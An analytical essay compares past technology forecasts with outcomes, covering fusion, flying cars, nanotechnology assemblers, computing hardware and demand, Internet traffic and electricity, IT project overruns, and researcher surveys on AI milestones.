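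Building things atom by atom is slow because even small objects contain so many atoms. A gram of carbon has about 5 × 10²², and an arm that placed a million atoms a second would need 1.6 billion years to assemble it. Drexler therefore wanted assemblers that could copy themselves. He imagined one made of a billion atoms, which could build a copy of itself at that speed in a thousand seconds. After 44 doublings, or about twelve hours, there would be 18 trillion assemblers, enough to build the gram in under an hour. The plan depends on building the first assembler, and engineers who lack atomically precise tools have no obvious way to make an atomically precise machine.

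Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. A chemical reaction involves the atom being placed and perhaps a dozen neighbours, so a machine that fully controlled the reaction would need an arm for each. The arms would not all fit, because they are made of atoms themselves. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also argued that atoms would stick to the arm and not come off, which he called the "sticky fingers" problem.

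Drexler answered in open letters and then in a debate that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003. He said he had never proposed a separate finger for each atom. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build a cell's proteins, already bring molecules together in the right position without controlling every atom, so Smalley's objection would imply that life is impossible.

Smalley accepted the comparison but objected that enzymes work in water, and that a machine limited to their chemistry could make the materials of living things but not steel or silicon chips. Drexler replied that biology showed only that molecular machines could exist, and that his own designs would work in a vacuum, with conveyors and rigid arms like those in a factory. Smalley answered that no computer program can make atoms go where chemistry does not let them, and accused Drexler of frightening children with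 tales of self-replicating robots.

Neither man could point to a decisive experiment. In the same year, physicists in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others in their place by mechanical contact alone. This is evidence against the strongest form of the sticky-fingers objection, but the experiment used only one kind of atom on one carefully prepared surface. A 2006 US National Research Council review, requested by Congress, concluded that nobody could reliably calculate the speed, error rate or range of reactions that molecular manufacturing systems would achieve, and recommended experiments.

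Most nanotechnology funding went to things other than assemblers. The US government spent more than $20 billion on nanotechnology, according to *What's Behind Technological Hype?* in Issues in Science and Technology, partly because the National Science Foundation forecast in 2001 that the market would reach $1 trillion by 2015. Around 2019, the market for graphene and carbon nanotubes, the most celebrated new materials, was still far below $5 billion. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the forecast also covered electronics, medicines and catalysts that use very small structures. That definition includes almost every modern chip and the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells, so one could argue that the forecast came true, although none of these products is an assembler.

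Nobody built a general-purpose assembler within Kurzweil's 25 years, and the closest progress has come from biology. Drexler's 1981 paper suggested starting with designed proteins, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new ones. These still work in water, as Smalley said they would have to. Nobody knows whether they can lead to machines that build harder materials, so nanotechnology's main constraint is partly a lack of scientific knowledge. Fusion researchers, by contrast, know the reaction works and need a machine that can withstand it.

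### Whether money would have been enough

Fusion researchers often answer jokes about their forecasts by pointing to a 1976 plan from the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). The plan set out five levels of government funding and gave a target date for a demonstration reactor at four of them.

| ERDA's funding path | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
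|---|---|---|
| Level of effort research | Perhaps never | No total |
| Moderately expanding | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Aggressive (main scenario) | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Except for the crash programme, a faster schedule would have cost slightly less in total, because the laboratories would have paid running costs for fewer years. But it would have cost far more each year. Annual spending in the main scenario would have approached $900 million in the late 1980s, in 1978 dollars.

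Congress passed a law in 1980 that called for a $20 billion, twenty-year fusion programme. But Ronald Reagan, who took office in January 1981, declared the energy crisis over, and his administration never carried out the law. In 1990 the magnetic and laser programmes together received $318 million, or about $160 million in 1978 dollars, roughly a fifth of what the main scenario had assigned to that year. Dean records that the United States built no major new tokamak after TFTR. Congress closed TFTR in 1997, and the country left ITER in 1998, although it later rejoined.

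The 1998 date depended on a budget that never arrived, so it is better treated as untested than as failed. People who remember it as a broken promise leave out that condition. The same thing happened to the 1990 panel, which assumed that annual funding would nearly double by 1996, but Congress cut it instead.

Lack of money does not fully explain fusion's delays, because projects that were funded also fell behind schedule. ERDA expected TFTR to start in mid-1981, but it started in December 1982. Its designers wanted it to break even, but its best result, in 1994, was about 11 megawatts of fusion power from 40 megawatts of heating. ITER has had a budget of many billions, and its research is scheduled to start sixteen years after the original date for first plasma.

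The planners also made little allowance for bad luck. If results in physics and engineering were only fair, the main scenario's date slipped from 1998 to 2005. If both were poor, the planners gave no date and promised only to reassess. GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, was less confident and warned legislators not to expect fusion to solve the country's energy problems in the near or medium term (GAO 1979). GAO's *Fusion*, a summary of the audit, adds that it was premature to assume researchers had identified all the problems.

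The American budget cannot explain the whole delay either. ERDA estimated the American share of the world's effort at about a third, and Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union had their own programmes but built no power plant. The United States has also spent more than $30 billion on fusion in 2017 dollars, which is more than half the inflation-adjusted cost of the main scenario, though the money was spread over more than sixty years. The cuts do explain why the records of 1996 and 1997 stood for so long, since the next step needed a bigger or stronger machine and nobody built one. It is much less certain that a reactor would have followed.

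Lack of funding explains less about flying cars and nanotechnology. Nanotechnology received plenty of money, but it went to research with different aims under the same name. Investors put billions into air taxis, and the dates still slipped.

### Energy use, institutions and physics

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who has worked on molecular nanotechnology, offers a broader explanation in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* He compared mid-century predictions, many from science fiction, with what happened, and found that technologies fell further short the more energy they needed. The energy available per person had grown steadily for centuries, by about 2% a year. Hall named this trend the Henry Adams curve, after the historian who had extrapolated coal production. The curve flattened in the United States in the 1970s. If it had continued for another fifty years, each American would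 now use about 2.7 times as much energy. Hall blames the flattening on regulation, lawsuits and a culture that came to regard energy use as wrong.

If Hall's explanation is right, physical technologies that need little energy should have done well and those that need a lot should have done badly. Flying cars fit this pattern, because hovering takes more than ten times the power of driving at a steady speed. Nanotechnology is an exception, since an assembler would not need unusual amounts of energy. Hall has to explain that case separately, arguing that established scientists captured the funding and shut out Drexler's ideas.

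The direction of causation is also unclear. If flying cars had failed because of noise and danger, people would have used less energy as a result, and Hall's correlation would look the same. Adjusted for inflation, American petrol was cheaper in the late 1990s than in almost any earlier year, which should have brought flying cars closer if energy were the constraint. For fusion, though, flat energy use did matter indirectly. ERDA listed the perceived need for fusion first among the factors that would set its pace, and support collapsed when the energy crisis ended.

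Hall's evidence on regulation comes mainly from small aircraft. American manufacturers delivered about 18,000 in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, as lawsuits over accidents raised their costs. In 1994 Congress limited manufacturers' liability for old aircraft, and deliveries rose again, but they have stayed below a quarter of the 1978 figure. Liability therefore contributed to the decline but probably wasn't the main cause. The Aerocar's failure is harder for Hall to explain by regulation, because it had federal approval and failed for lack of customers long before the 1970s.

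Thiel puts more weight on institutions. His investment firm's slogan, which The Roots of Progress quotes, is "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters", the length of an early Twitter post. He has compared the roughly $100,000 needed to start a software company with the billion dollars it may cost to get a drug approved. He thinks governments regulated physical technology heavily and left information technology alone, while large organisations became too cautious to attempt difficult projects.

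If he is right, the same technology should move faster under lighter rules or in newer organisations, however hard the physics. EHang's early certificate in China supports him. So does Commonwealth Fusion, which has nearly finished SPARC eight years after the company was founded, while ITER has been under construction for sixteen years. But SPARC is much smaller, uses superconductors that were not available at this scale when ITER's designers chose their magnets, and is behind schedule too. Certification also did not increase the range of EHang's aircraft.

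Helion is a cleaner test of Thiel's explanation that regulation held these technologies back. *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that Washington State has given Helion's planned plant the two main licences it needs for radioactive materials and emissions. Helion still hedged on its date a few months later, so a lack of permission was not holding it back. Thiel's explanation is also weak for nanotechnology, because no regulator forbade anyone to build an assembler.

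Smil blames physics and the slow pace at which engineers can improve machines that handle energy and materials. Physical laws are the same in every country, so if he is right, no change of government, budget or law will bring a technology forward very much. If the other three explanations were right, we would expect some country to have got well ahead, but none has a commercial fusion plant, a flying car for commuters or an assembler. This is the best single piece of evidence for Smil, though countries also copy each other's priorities and rules, which could explain the same result.

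His explanation fits the timing less well. Fusion performance improved faster than chips for two decades, then stopped improving when new machines stopped being built, which slow physical progress cannot explain. Solar power, also a physical way of making electricity, became far cheaper than experts expected. The physics of nanotechnology is still in dispute. Flying cars fit his explanation best, because hovering takes so much power and batteries store so little energy per kilogram that designers have little room under any regulations.

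The evidence points to a different mix of causes for each technology. Fusion faced hard physics, then lost its funding, and still faces untested engineering. Noise, danger and the cost of proving safety held back flying cars, and batteries also limit the electric versions. In nanotechnology, nobody has yet shown how to begin building an assembler. No single cause proposed for physical technologies in general fits all three cases.

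### What hand-picked cases can show

People remember fusion, flying cars and nanotechnology because they failed, so they don't show how often physical technologies fail. In Kott and Perconti's study, 30 of the 43 forecasts about physical military technology counted as hits. A reader who knew only the 13 misses would conclude that such forecasts never come true. Jet airliners and container ships also had to overcome high costs, safety rules and public objections, but because they worked, few people cite them.

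Looking only at failures also makes their causes look stronger than they are. Fusion, flying cars and nanotechnology all involve matter, met sceptical experts and attracted enthusiasts, and any of these could seem to explain the failures until one checks whether successful technologies shared them. With four explanations and only three cases, it is also easy to fit a story afterwards. Smil, Hall and Thiel all wrote after they knew how the cases had turned out. Only ERDA's planners wrote beforehand, and their forecasts were never tested because nobody supplied the funding.

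Cases can still refute sweeping claims. TFTR's missed target shows that money was not fusion's only problem, and the Aerocar shows that a flying car could be built and approved. Cases can also show where to look for a constraint. A forecaster in 1976 who asked only whether plasma would stay hot would have missed tritium, neutrons and the politics of energy prices.

Past projects can't settle whether budgets and institutions delayed fusion, but SPARC will soon provide a test. It has the money that earlier American tokamaks lacked, and its builders answer to investors instead of 35 governments. If it reaches a gain of 10 within a few years of starting, that explanation will look much better. If the plasma behaves worse than the models predict, Smil and the auditors of 1979 will have the stronger claim. Even success would leave the problems of neutron damage and tritium supply unsolved, because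 SPARC will run in short pulses and will not make its own fuel.

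## Computing forecasts that came out too high or too low

Computing also has its hand-picked cases, which people usually quote to show that experts underestimated it. In a favourite example, Thomas Watson of IBM supposedly said in 1943 that the world would need about five computers, but nobody has found a record of the remark. Forecasts that gave a figure and a date are better evidence, and they missed in both directions. If a forecast of a growing quantity is too low, it is also too late, because the quantity passes the forecast figure before the date given.

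### Chips and memory

Gordon Bell, who ran research and development at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, reviewed old forecasts in a talk printed in Denning's collection *Talking Back to the Machine*. In 1969 a panel of experts convened by the US Navy's supply command forecast the next 15 years of computing and expected large memories to hold about four megabytes. By the early 1980s IBM's largest mainframes could hold 32. Bell himself told an audience at MIT in 1972 that chips would improve for six more years and then level off, but the number of transistors on a chip was still doubling every 18 months when he gave his talk in the late 1990s. He blamed the engineer's point of view, since someone who works on three-year product cycles can see about two products ahead and so tends to forecast six more years of progress followed by a plateau.

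In *The Future of Microprocessors* (Yu, 1996), Albert Yu, Intel's head of microprocessor products, checked a forecast of 1996 chips that he and his colleagues had made in 1989. They got the width of the circuit lines exactly right. Their transistor forecast was a little too high, at 8 million against an actual 6 million, and their speed forecast was far too low, at 100 million instructions per second against an actual 400 million. Yu credited the extra speed to designers who had found ways to do more in each clock cycle. Intel had also underestimated how much its factories would cost. A factory for its newest chips cost $200 million in 1986 and $2 billion in 1996.

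The transistor forecasts were close but slightly too high. In 1989 Intel expected a processor to have 50 million transistors in 2000, and the Pentium 4 released that year had 42 million. In 1996 Yu expected 350 million in 2006, and that year's Core 2 Duo had 291 million. At one doubling every two years, each error amounts to less than a year of progress.

Clock speed, the number of ticks per second that pace a processor's work, was much harder to forecast. In August 2001, Intel executive Paul Otellini said the Pentium 4 design should reach 10 gigahertz (GHz) during its lifetime, according to Grevstad's *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4* (2001). AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at &lt; 1 volt* had described 8 to 10 GHz as realistic within five years, because the clock speed of Intel's previous design had risen almost ninefold. In 2002, Intel's chief technology officer, Pat Gelsinger, forecast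 15 GHz desktop chips by 2010, according to IT World Canada.

| Intel's forecast made in | For the year | Forecast clock speed | Fastest Intel desktop chip that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 1996 | 0.15 GHz | 0.2 GHz |
| 1989 | 2000 | 0.25 GHz | 1.5 GHz |
| 1996 | 2000 | 0.7 to 0.9 GHz | 1.5 GHz |
| 1996 | 2006 | 4 GHz | Just under 4 GHz |
| 2002 | 2010 | 15 GHz | Under 4 GHz |

Intel's clock-speed forecasts were too low while speeds were accelerating and too high once they stalled. In 2004 it cancelled a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4. CDRinfo's *Intel kills plans for 4GHz Pentium* quotes an analyst who thought Intel could have built it, since hobbyists were already running the chip at 6 GHz. But testing it for ordinary use would have cost more than the few thousand sales were worth, and heat was probably another reason. The fastest desktop chips still run at only about 6 GHz.

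The cause was the end of Dennard scaling. Luu, who was following the industry's plans at the time, recalls that undergraduate courses already taught that it was coming. Intel's executives knew at least as much about chips as the lecturers did, but they were speaking at events meant to win customers and software developers.

Extrapolation also depends heavily on the rate chosen. Bell started with a memory chip of about a thousand bits in 1972, assumed capacity would double every 18 months, and forecast 40 billion bits by 2010 (he said gigabytes, but his starting point was in bits). Main-memory chips in 2010 held about 4 billion bits, so his forecast was ten times too high. Doubling every two years, the usual statement of Moore's law, would have given about half a billion bits, which is eight times too low. In the same talk he thought a supercomputer might, in theory, reach a thousand trillion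 calculations per second by 2010, and IBM built one that did in 2008.

### What software would be able to do

Bell predicted in 1960 that speech recognition would arrive by 1980. He had worked on it for a year and left the field because he thought it was a twenty-year problem. By the late 1990s he called it a forty-year problem and said his forecasts were usually "optimistic by a factor of two". In 1962 the head of the research laboratories at the electronics company RCA described a chain of three machines that would type what a person said, translate it, and speak the translation. Such products took about half a century to become common.

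Computers with many processors working together also came late, partly because programmers found it hard to divide a task among the processors. Bell had planned a machine with a thousand processors for 1989, but it became available in 1996.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project in 1982. Within ten years, it was supposed to produce computers that would reason from stored knowledge and communicate with people in ordinary language. One goal was a translation program with a vocabulary of 100,000 words that would do 90% of the work correctly and leave the rest to people. By 1992 the researchers had built working parallel machines with hundreds of processors, but no program that translated or conversed as planned. That June, Andrew Pollack reported in The New York Times that the ministry had spent more than $400 million and was offering the software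 free to anyone.

The project's planners expected too much of software that reasons by logical rules, as many early AI forecasters did. They also underestimated ordinary chips, which improved so quickly that the project's specially designed processors had lost most of their advantage by the time they were ready.

### What the public would buy

AT&T, the American telephone company, had invented cellular telephony and had to decide in the early 1980s whether to invest in it. According to WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T in 1980 to expect 900,000 American mobile phone users by 2000. Sisodia, a business professor writing in the early 1990s, gave the same figure but credited it to AT&T's own Bell Labs, so the figure was probably reported correctly, but its source is uncertain. According to TWICE's report of an industry survey, the United States had 110 million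 subscribers at the end of 2000, about 120 times the forecast. The country had passed 900,000 in 1987.

Others in the business were nearly as cautious. According to RCR Wireless, in early 1984, when fewer than 50,000 Americans had a mobile phone, a marketing director's forecast of more than 2 million by the end of the century sounded boastful. AT&T let its cellular business go when the government broke up the company that year, then paid more than $11 billion for another mobile operator a decade later.

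Forecasters kept underestimating the mobile phone market after it had taken off. Tim Kelly of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, collected trade-press forecasts from 1991 and 1992 in *Forecasting the mobile communications market* (Kelly, 1996). One firm had expected growth of 15% a year, but the market grew by 48.8%. Three others had forecast between 11.5 and 20 million subscribers in Europe by 2000, but Europe had more than 19 million by the middle of 1995. Kelly also listed five new forecasts of worldwide subscribers in 2000, which ranged from 200 million to 350 million and included the ITU's own 260 million. The actual figure was about 740 million, more than twice the highest forecast.

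Kelly's explanation was that the market kept changing while people were forecasting it. Mobile phones began as equipment for drivers and travelling professionals. Governments then licensed competing operators, prices fell, and teenagers and grandmothers bought phones. Japan let customers buy their own handsets from 1994, and its subscribers rose by 87% the following year. Estimates of how many people would buy a phone at 1980 prices soon became irrelevant.

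Falling prices probably also explain why Intel sold more chips than it planned. While designing the Pentium, Intel expected to sell about 3 million of them in 1995. Yu put actual sales at close to 60 million. His figure is probably too high, since it is roughly the number of personal computers of every kind sold that year. Even a third of it, though, would be almost seven times the forecast. Yu admitted that the company had "historically erred on the side of underestimating microprocessor demand".

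AT&T made the opposite mistake with the Picturephone, a telephone with a screen and camera. Lucky recalled that its mathematicians modelled sales on the spread of a plague, because people are more likely to catch the plague, or to want a videophone, when more of their neighbours have it. The company opened a commercial service in Pittsburgh in 1970 at $160 a month, and executives talked of a million sets by 1980. The service never had more than a few hundred subscribers. Like an epidemic, it needed enough early cases to get going, but a videophone is of little use to its first buyers because they have nobody to call.

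Forecasts for videophones continued to be too high. In 1996 Bell bet a friend that they would be in wide use by 2001, but he soon expected to lose. Forecasters in the 1990s also expected virtual reality headsets to be common in homes by about 2000, but Quartz notes that they remain a minority interest. The idea of the paperless office dates from a 1975 magazine article that predicted paper would last about ten more years, but offices used more of it through most of the 1990s because computers and cheap printers made documents easy to produce.

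Some forecasts about the Internet were too low, while others from the same period were too high. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer known for tracking down a hacker, wrote in 1995 that online shopping would never work and that no database would replace the daily newspaper. Nicholas Negroponte, the head of a technology laboratory at MIT, expected a billion people to be using the web by 2000. Bell bet him $1,000 that he was wrong and won. According to Quartz, the Internet had about 361 million users that year. A writer could therefore present the Internet as a technology that people underestimated or overestimated, depending on which of the two forecasts they quoted.

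### Internet traffic

In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce reported that traffic on the Internet was doubling every 100 days. Investors and telephone companies used this claim about current growth as a forecast. Doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by about 12.6 in a year and by about 2,000 in three years. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T, found that traffic was roughly doubling each year, which multiplies it by 8 in three years. In *Internet growth* (Odlyzko), he pointed out that even this rate was unprecedented.

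The claim had some basis. Traffic on the main networks grew about elevenfold a year in 1995 and 1996, doubling every 105 days, and then growth returned to its earlier pace. People were still repeating the figure in 2000. In March of that year, the chairman of London's main Internet exchange said its traffic doubled about every hundred days, but the exchange's own statistics showed that doubling took more than 200.

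Some of the confusion came from mixing up traffic and capacity, the amount of traffic that the cables could carry. NANOG's *historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, traces the Commerce Department's figure to Mike O'Dell of UUNET, one of the largest network operators. In May 2000 O'Dell said that UUNET's capacity doubled every four months. At the end of that year he wrote that traffic was doubling yearly while capacity grew eightfold. At those rates, capacity per unit of traffic would quadruple every year.

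Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, blamed the telecommunications crash of 2000 on investors' discovery that the industry had built far more capacity than anyone was using. People had overestimated an information technology that was growing faster than Moore's law because they believed it was growing even faster.

### The Internet's electricity

On 31 May 1999, *Forbes* published "Dig more coal – the PCs are coming", by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. They estimated that the Internet used 8% of American electricity and that all computing used 13%. They wrote that it was reasonable to expect half of the country's grid to be powering the digital economy within a decade. Chips were becoming more efficient, but Huber and Mills thought the use of chips was growing much faster, partly because they too believed that web traffic was doubling every three months.

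*Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins 1999) contains the article and the dispute that followed, much of which concerned how much electricity a typical computer used. Huber and Mills assumed that a computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts for 12 hours a week, or 624 kilowatt-hours a year. They raised this to about 1,000 kilowatt-hours, perhaps to allow for heavier use in offices. In a letter to the magazine, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and others replied that a computer and monitor drew about 150 watts, so a home machine used 12 hours a week would need 94 kilowatt-hours a year. They estimated that the average office machine used the equivalent of a constant 60 watts, or about 526 kilowatt-hours a year. By these figures, Huber and Mills's estimate was about ten times too high for homes and twice too high for offices. The critics thought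 they had also counted twice as many office computers as existed.

After Mills defended the estimate before Congress in February 2000, Jonathan Koomey, one of the Berkeley researchers, responded with *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey, 2000). It put all office, telephone and network equipment, including the electricity used to make it, at about 3% of American electricity consumption. If the Internet had been adding as much demand as Mills thought, growth in electricity sales should have sped up. Instead it slowed from 2.6% a year between 1985 and 1995 to 2.1% a year after that, although the economy was growing faster. Mills had also argued that much of computing's consumption was hidden in the "other" category of official statistics. Koomey replied that nearly two-thirds of that category was an accounting correction unrelated to computers.

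Both sides had sponsors with an interest in the answer. A group set up by coal suppliers had paid for part of Mills's work, and the US Environmental Protection Agency, which ran a programme to promote efficient computers, paid for Koomey's. But Koomey relied on measurements of real machines, and later results supported him. Berkeley Lab's *Energy End-Use Forecasting* reports that the research organisation RAND concluded in 2002 that computing could not plausibly take half of the country's electricity even within twenty years. RAND's own scenarios put office and communications equipment below 5%. Data centres, which house the Internet's servers, used about 2% in 2010, which NASEO (2026) compares with the *Forbes* forecast.

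Huber and Mills started from an estimate of current use that was about four times too high. They also expected computing's share to grow nearly fourfold in ten years. Applied to Koomey's 3%, that growth would have produced about 12%, still more than twice RAND's upper figure. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025) reports that data centres' consumption roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, which led the industry to work on efficiency, and that it grew little from 2010 to 2018. By overestimating electricity use, Huber and Mills underestimated how much computers would improve, so a defender of computing's record can fairly count this as a case of underestimating the technology.

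Berkeley Lab's 2016 scenarios, by contrast, came out too low. Data Center Dynamics reported that by 2018 data centres were using more electricity than in any of them, because the researchers had not foreseen the growth of servers for AI. Consumption rose from 58 terawatt-hours in 2014 to 176 in 2023, according to Berkeley Lab (2025). Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that data centres used 4.7% of American electricity in 2024, and they forecast 11.8% for 2030.

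Even the top of the 2030 range, 15.3%, is far below half, and it comes three decades after Mills's article. Mills could still say that he was right about the direction and early on the date. In *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (Koomey, 2026), Koomey and his co-authors still warn of a long-standing tendency to overestimate the energy that information technology uses. Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, funded their 2025 report.

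### Projects that ran over budget

Much of computing consists of organisations installing systems for payroll, tax or patient records, and there is extensive data on how the costs compared with managers' forecasts. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at the University of Oxford, and Alexander Budzier examined 1,471 IT projects in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011). The average project cost 27% more than planned. One in six ran over budget by an average of 200% and over schedule by almost 70%.

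In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner compared 25 kinds of project, using a database of more than 16,000 projects. The table lists some of these kinds. A project counts as a severe overrun if it cost at least 50% more than its budget, after inflation.

| Kind of project | Average overrun | Share with a severe overrun | Average overrun among those |
|---|---|---|---|
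| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 37% | 186% |
| Information technology | 73% | 18% | 447% |
| Buildings | 62% | 39% | 206% |
| Rail | 39% | 28% | 116% |
| Roads | 16% | 11% | 102% |
| Wind power | 13% | 7% | 97% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 50% |

On average, IT projects overran their budgets about as badly as dams, and only four kinds of project did worse. But the IT overruns were more concentrated, with 18% of projects costing, on average, more than five times what their managers expected. No other kind of project in the list had severe overruns this large. The other 82% of IT projects must have averaged about 9% under budget to produce the overall figure.

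These figures do not follow the division between physical and information technology. Solar and wind farms, which are physical, stayed closest to their budgets of all the projects in the table. Flyvbjerg's explanation resembles Whitney's account of chips. A solar farm repeats the same panel thousands of times, so its builders learn quickly and a mistake affects one panel. A new computer system for a tax agency is a single object that has to fit that agency's rules and old records, and in that respect it resembles a nuclear plant more than a microprocessor.

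The evidence has limits. Public agencies ran 92% of the projects in the 2011 study, though Flyvbjerg and Budzier found little difference between those and the private ones. An overrun depends on the budget as much as on the project, and managers who want approval have a reason to submit a low budget. But the sample is large and includes ordinary projects as well as famous disasters.

### How firmly the cases support a pattern

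Forecasters seem to have been right or too cautious about hardware and too optimistic about software and project delivery. The evidence is considerably stronger for some parts of this pattern than for others.

Intel's record is the best evidence for hardware, because the company settled on its list of measures in 1989 and reported its inaccurate forecasts along with its accurate ones. Forecasts of the number of transistors were off by less than a year's progress. Forecasts of performance were too low in the 1990s, and those of clock speed were first too low and then much too high. Computing hardware forecasts were right or too low until about 2000, but the best-known forecast made after that was too high.

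The three software forecasts all missed in the same direction, but if each miss were equally likely to be too high or too low, three would agree one time in four by chance. They also aren't independent, because speech recognition, machine translation and the Fifth Generation project all ran into the difficulty of getting computers to handle human language, so they amount to little more than one case. Other software surprised people. Yu remarked that nobody had predicted the spreadsheet before the personal computer existed.

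Forecasts of public demand do not fit the pattern. They were too high for videophones and virtual reality and too low for mobile phones and personal computers. The largest error was a forecast 120 times too low. The sample is also doubtful, because writers repeat forecasts that were badly wrong, as Kelly did under the heading "Getting it wrong", and rarely collect those that were nearly right.

Demand for physical inventions has also surprised people. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but lists exceptions, including mobile phones, computers, cars and railways.

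## Forecasts of AI abilities compared with results

The first forecasts of artificial intelligence, like those of speech recognition and the Fifth Generation project, predicted success too early. They came from the people who had written the earliest AI programs. In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a lecture he had written with Allen Newell, with whom he had built a program that proved theorems in logic. They published the lecture's four predictions in 1958, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements".

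IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. If computing power doubled every two years, it grew about a millionfold between the lecture and the match. Deep Blue used that power to examine some 200 million positions a second. This supports the claim that early AI researchers lacked computing power more than ideas, but only for a game that a machine can win largely by searching through moves.

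When the computer scientist William Rapaport asked Simon for the source of the chess prediction, Simon replied that the four forecasts had been "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). A lenient reader could count the psychology forecast as correct, since "qualitative statements" covers almost any theory. The forecast about a theorem came true in 1996 at the earliest, when a program by William McCune settled a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s.

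In 1960, Simon made his broadest forecast, which he reprinted in a 1965 book: within twenty years, machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, points out that Simon did not expect machines to take every job. Simon thought companies would use them where their advantage was largest, and that people would keep work such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. He made separate forecasts of capability and adoption, and the capability forecast was wrong by decades.

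The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine able to design better versions of itself would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. The expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24, much as it did for fusion.

Other researchers were more cautious. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when machines would match an adult's intelligence. About 27% said within twenty years, 32% said twenty to fifty, and 42% said more than fifty. Nearly six in ten were too early, but the largest group has not yet been proved wrong. The most quoted forecast of the period, three to eight years, comes from a 1970 article in *Life* that attributed it to Marvin Minsky of MIT. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found the article full of errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

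### The researcher surveys of 2016 and 2022

Few experts put dates on human-level AI between the 1970s and the 2000s, so there are few forecasts from that period to compare with results. The next large set came from Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. In 2016 they wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 people, or 21%, replied. Respondents estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving theorems. A milestone counted as reached once a top laboratory could achieve it within a year if it tried.

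Two people have checked the forecasts against results. Levermore (2023) judged that the researchers had expected AI to reach about nine milestones by early 2023 and that it had reached ten. He also calculated their *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Their score would have been worse if all their forecasts had been 1.5 times slower or 1.5 times faster, so their errors were not mainly in one direction.

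In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander also found that about as many milestones came early as late. He compared the earlier answers with those from 2022, when Grace asked about 740 researchers the same questions. The table gives some of the median forecasts from both years and the results as Alexander judged them in 2023.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Result by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
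| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not yet |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | Not yet |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not yet |
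| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2066 | 2037 | Not yet |

When Alexander was writing in 2023, nine milestones in the 2022 survey had come sooner than the researchers expected. None could have come late by then, because the earliest date they had given was 2024. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Well-calibrated forecasters would expect about three such surprises among 32 milestones. Some respondents were out of date, since a program had already beaten professional poker players in 2019.

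Alexander's explanation is that people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds reasonable and do not work out a date. Someone who thinks a task is of middling difficulty says "about six years" in 2016 and again in 2022. Over that period the median forecast date moved three years later, about half the shift expected if everyone had repeated the same number of years. If this explanation is right, the 2016 group may have looked accurate partly because the breakthrough in language models happened to come about six years later.

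The answers also depended on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which a milestone had a 50% chance, and others for its chance within a given number of years. The second wording usually drew later forecasts. Alexander used only the first, which gives 2023 for the history essay. Grace and colleagues averaged the two, which gives 2026, so by their figure AI was three years early instead of on time. Wording also affected forecasts of when machines would outperform people at everything. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. They said 2138 when asked when machines could do every occupation, which is nearly the same question.

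By Levermore's count, AI progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics. Slow progress on laundry fits the contrast between physical and information technology, but slow progress on Angry Birds does not, because the game is software. The Angry Birds result may not reflect what AI could do, because laboratories had good reasons to work on language and almost none to work on the game, and Levermore could only count what they had published.

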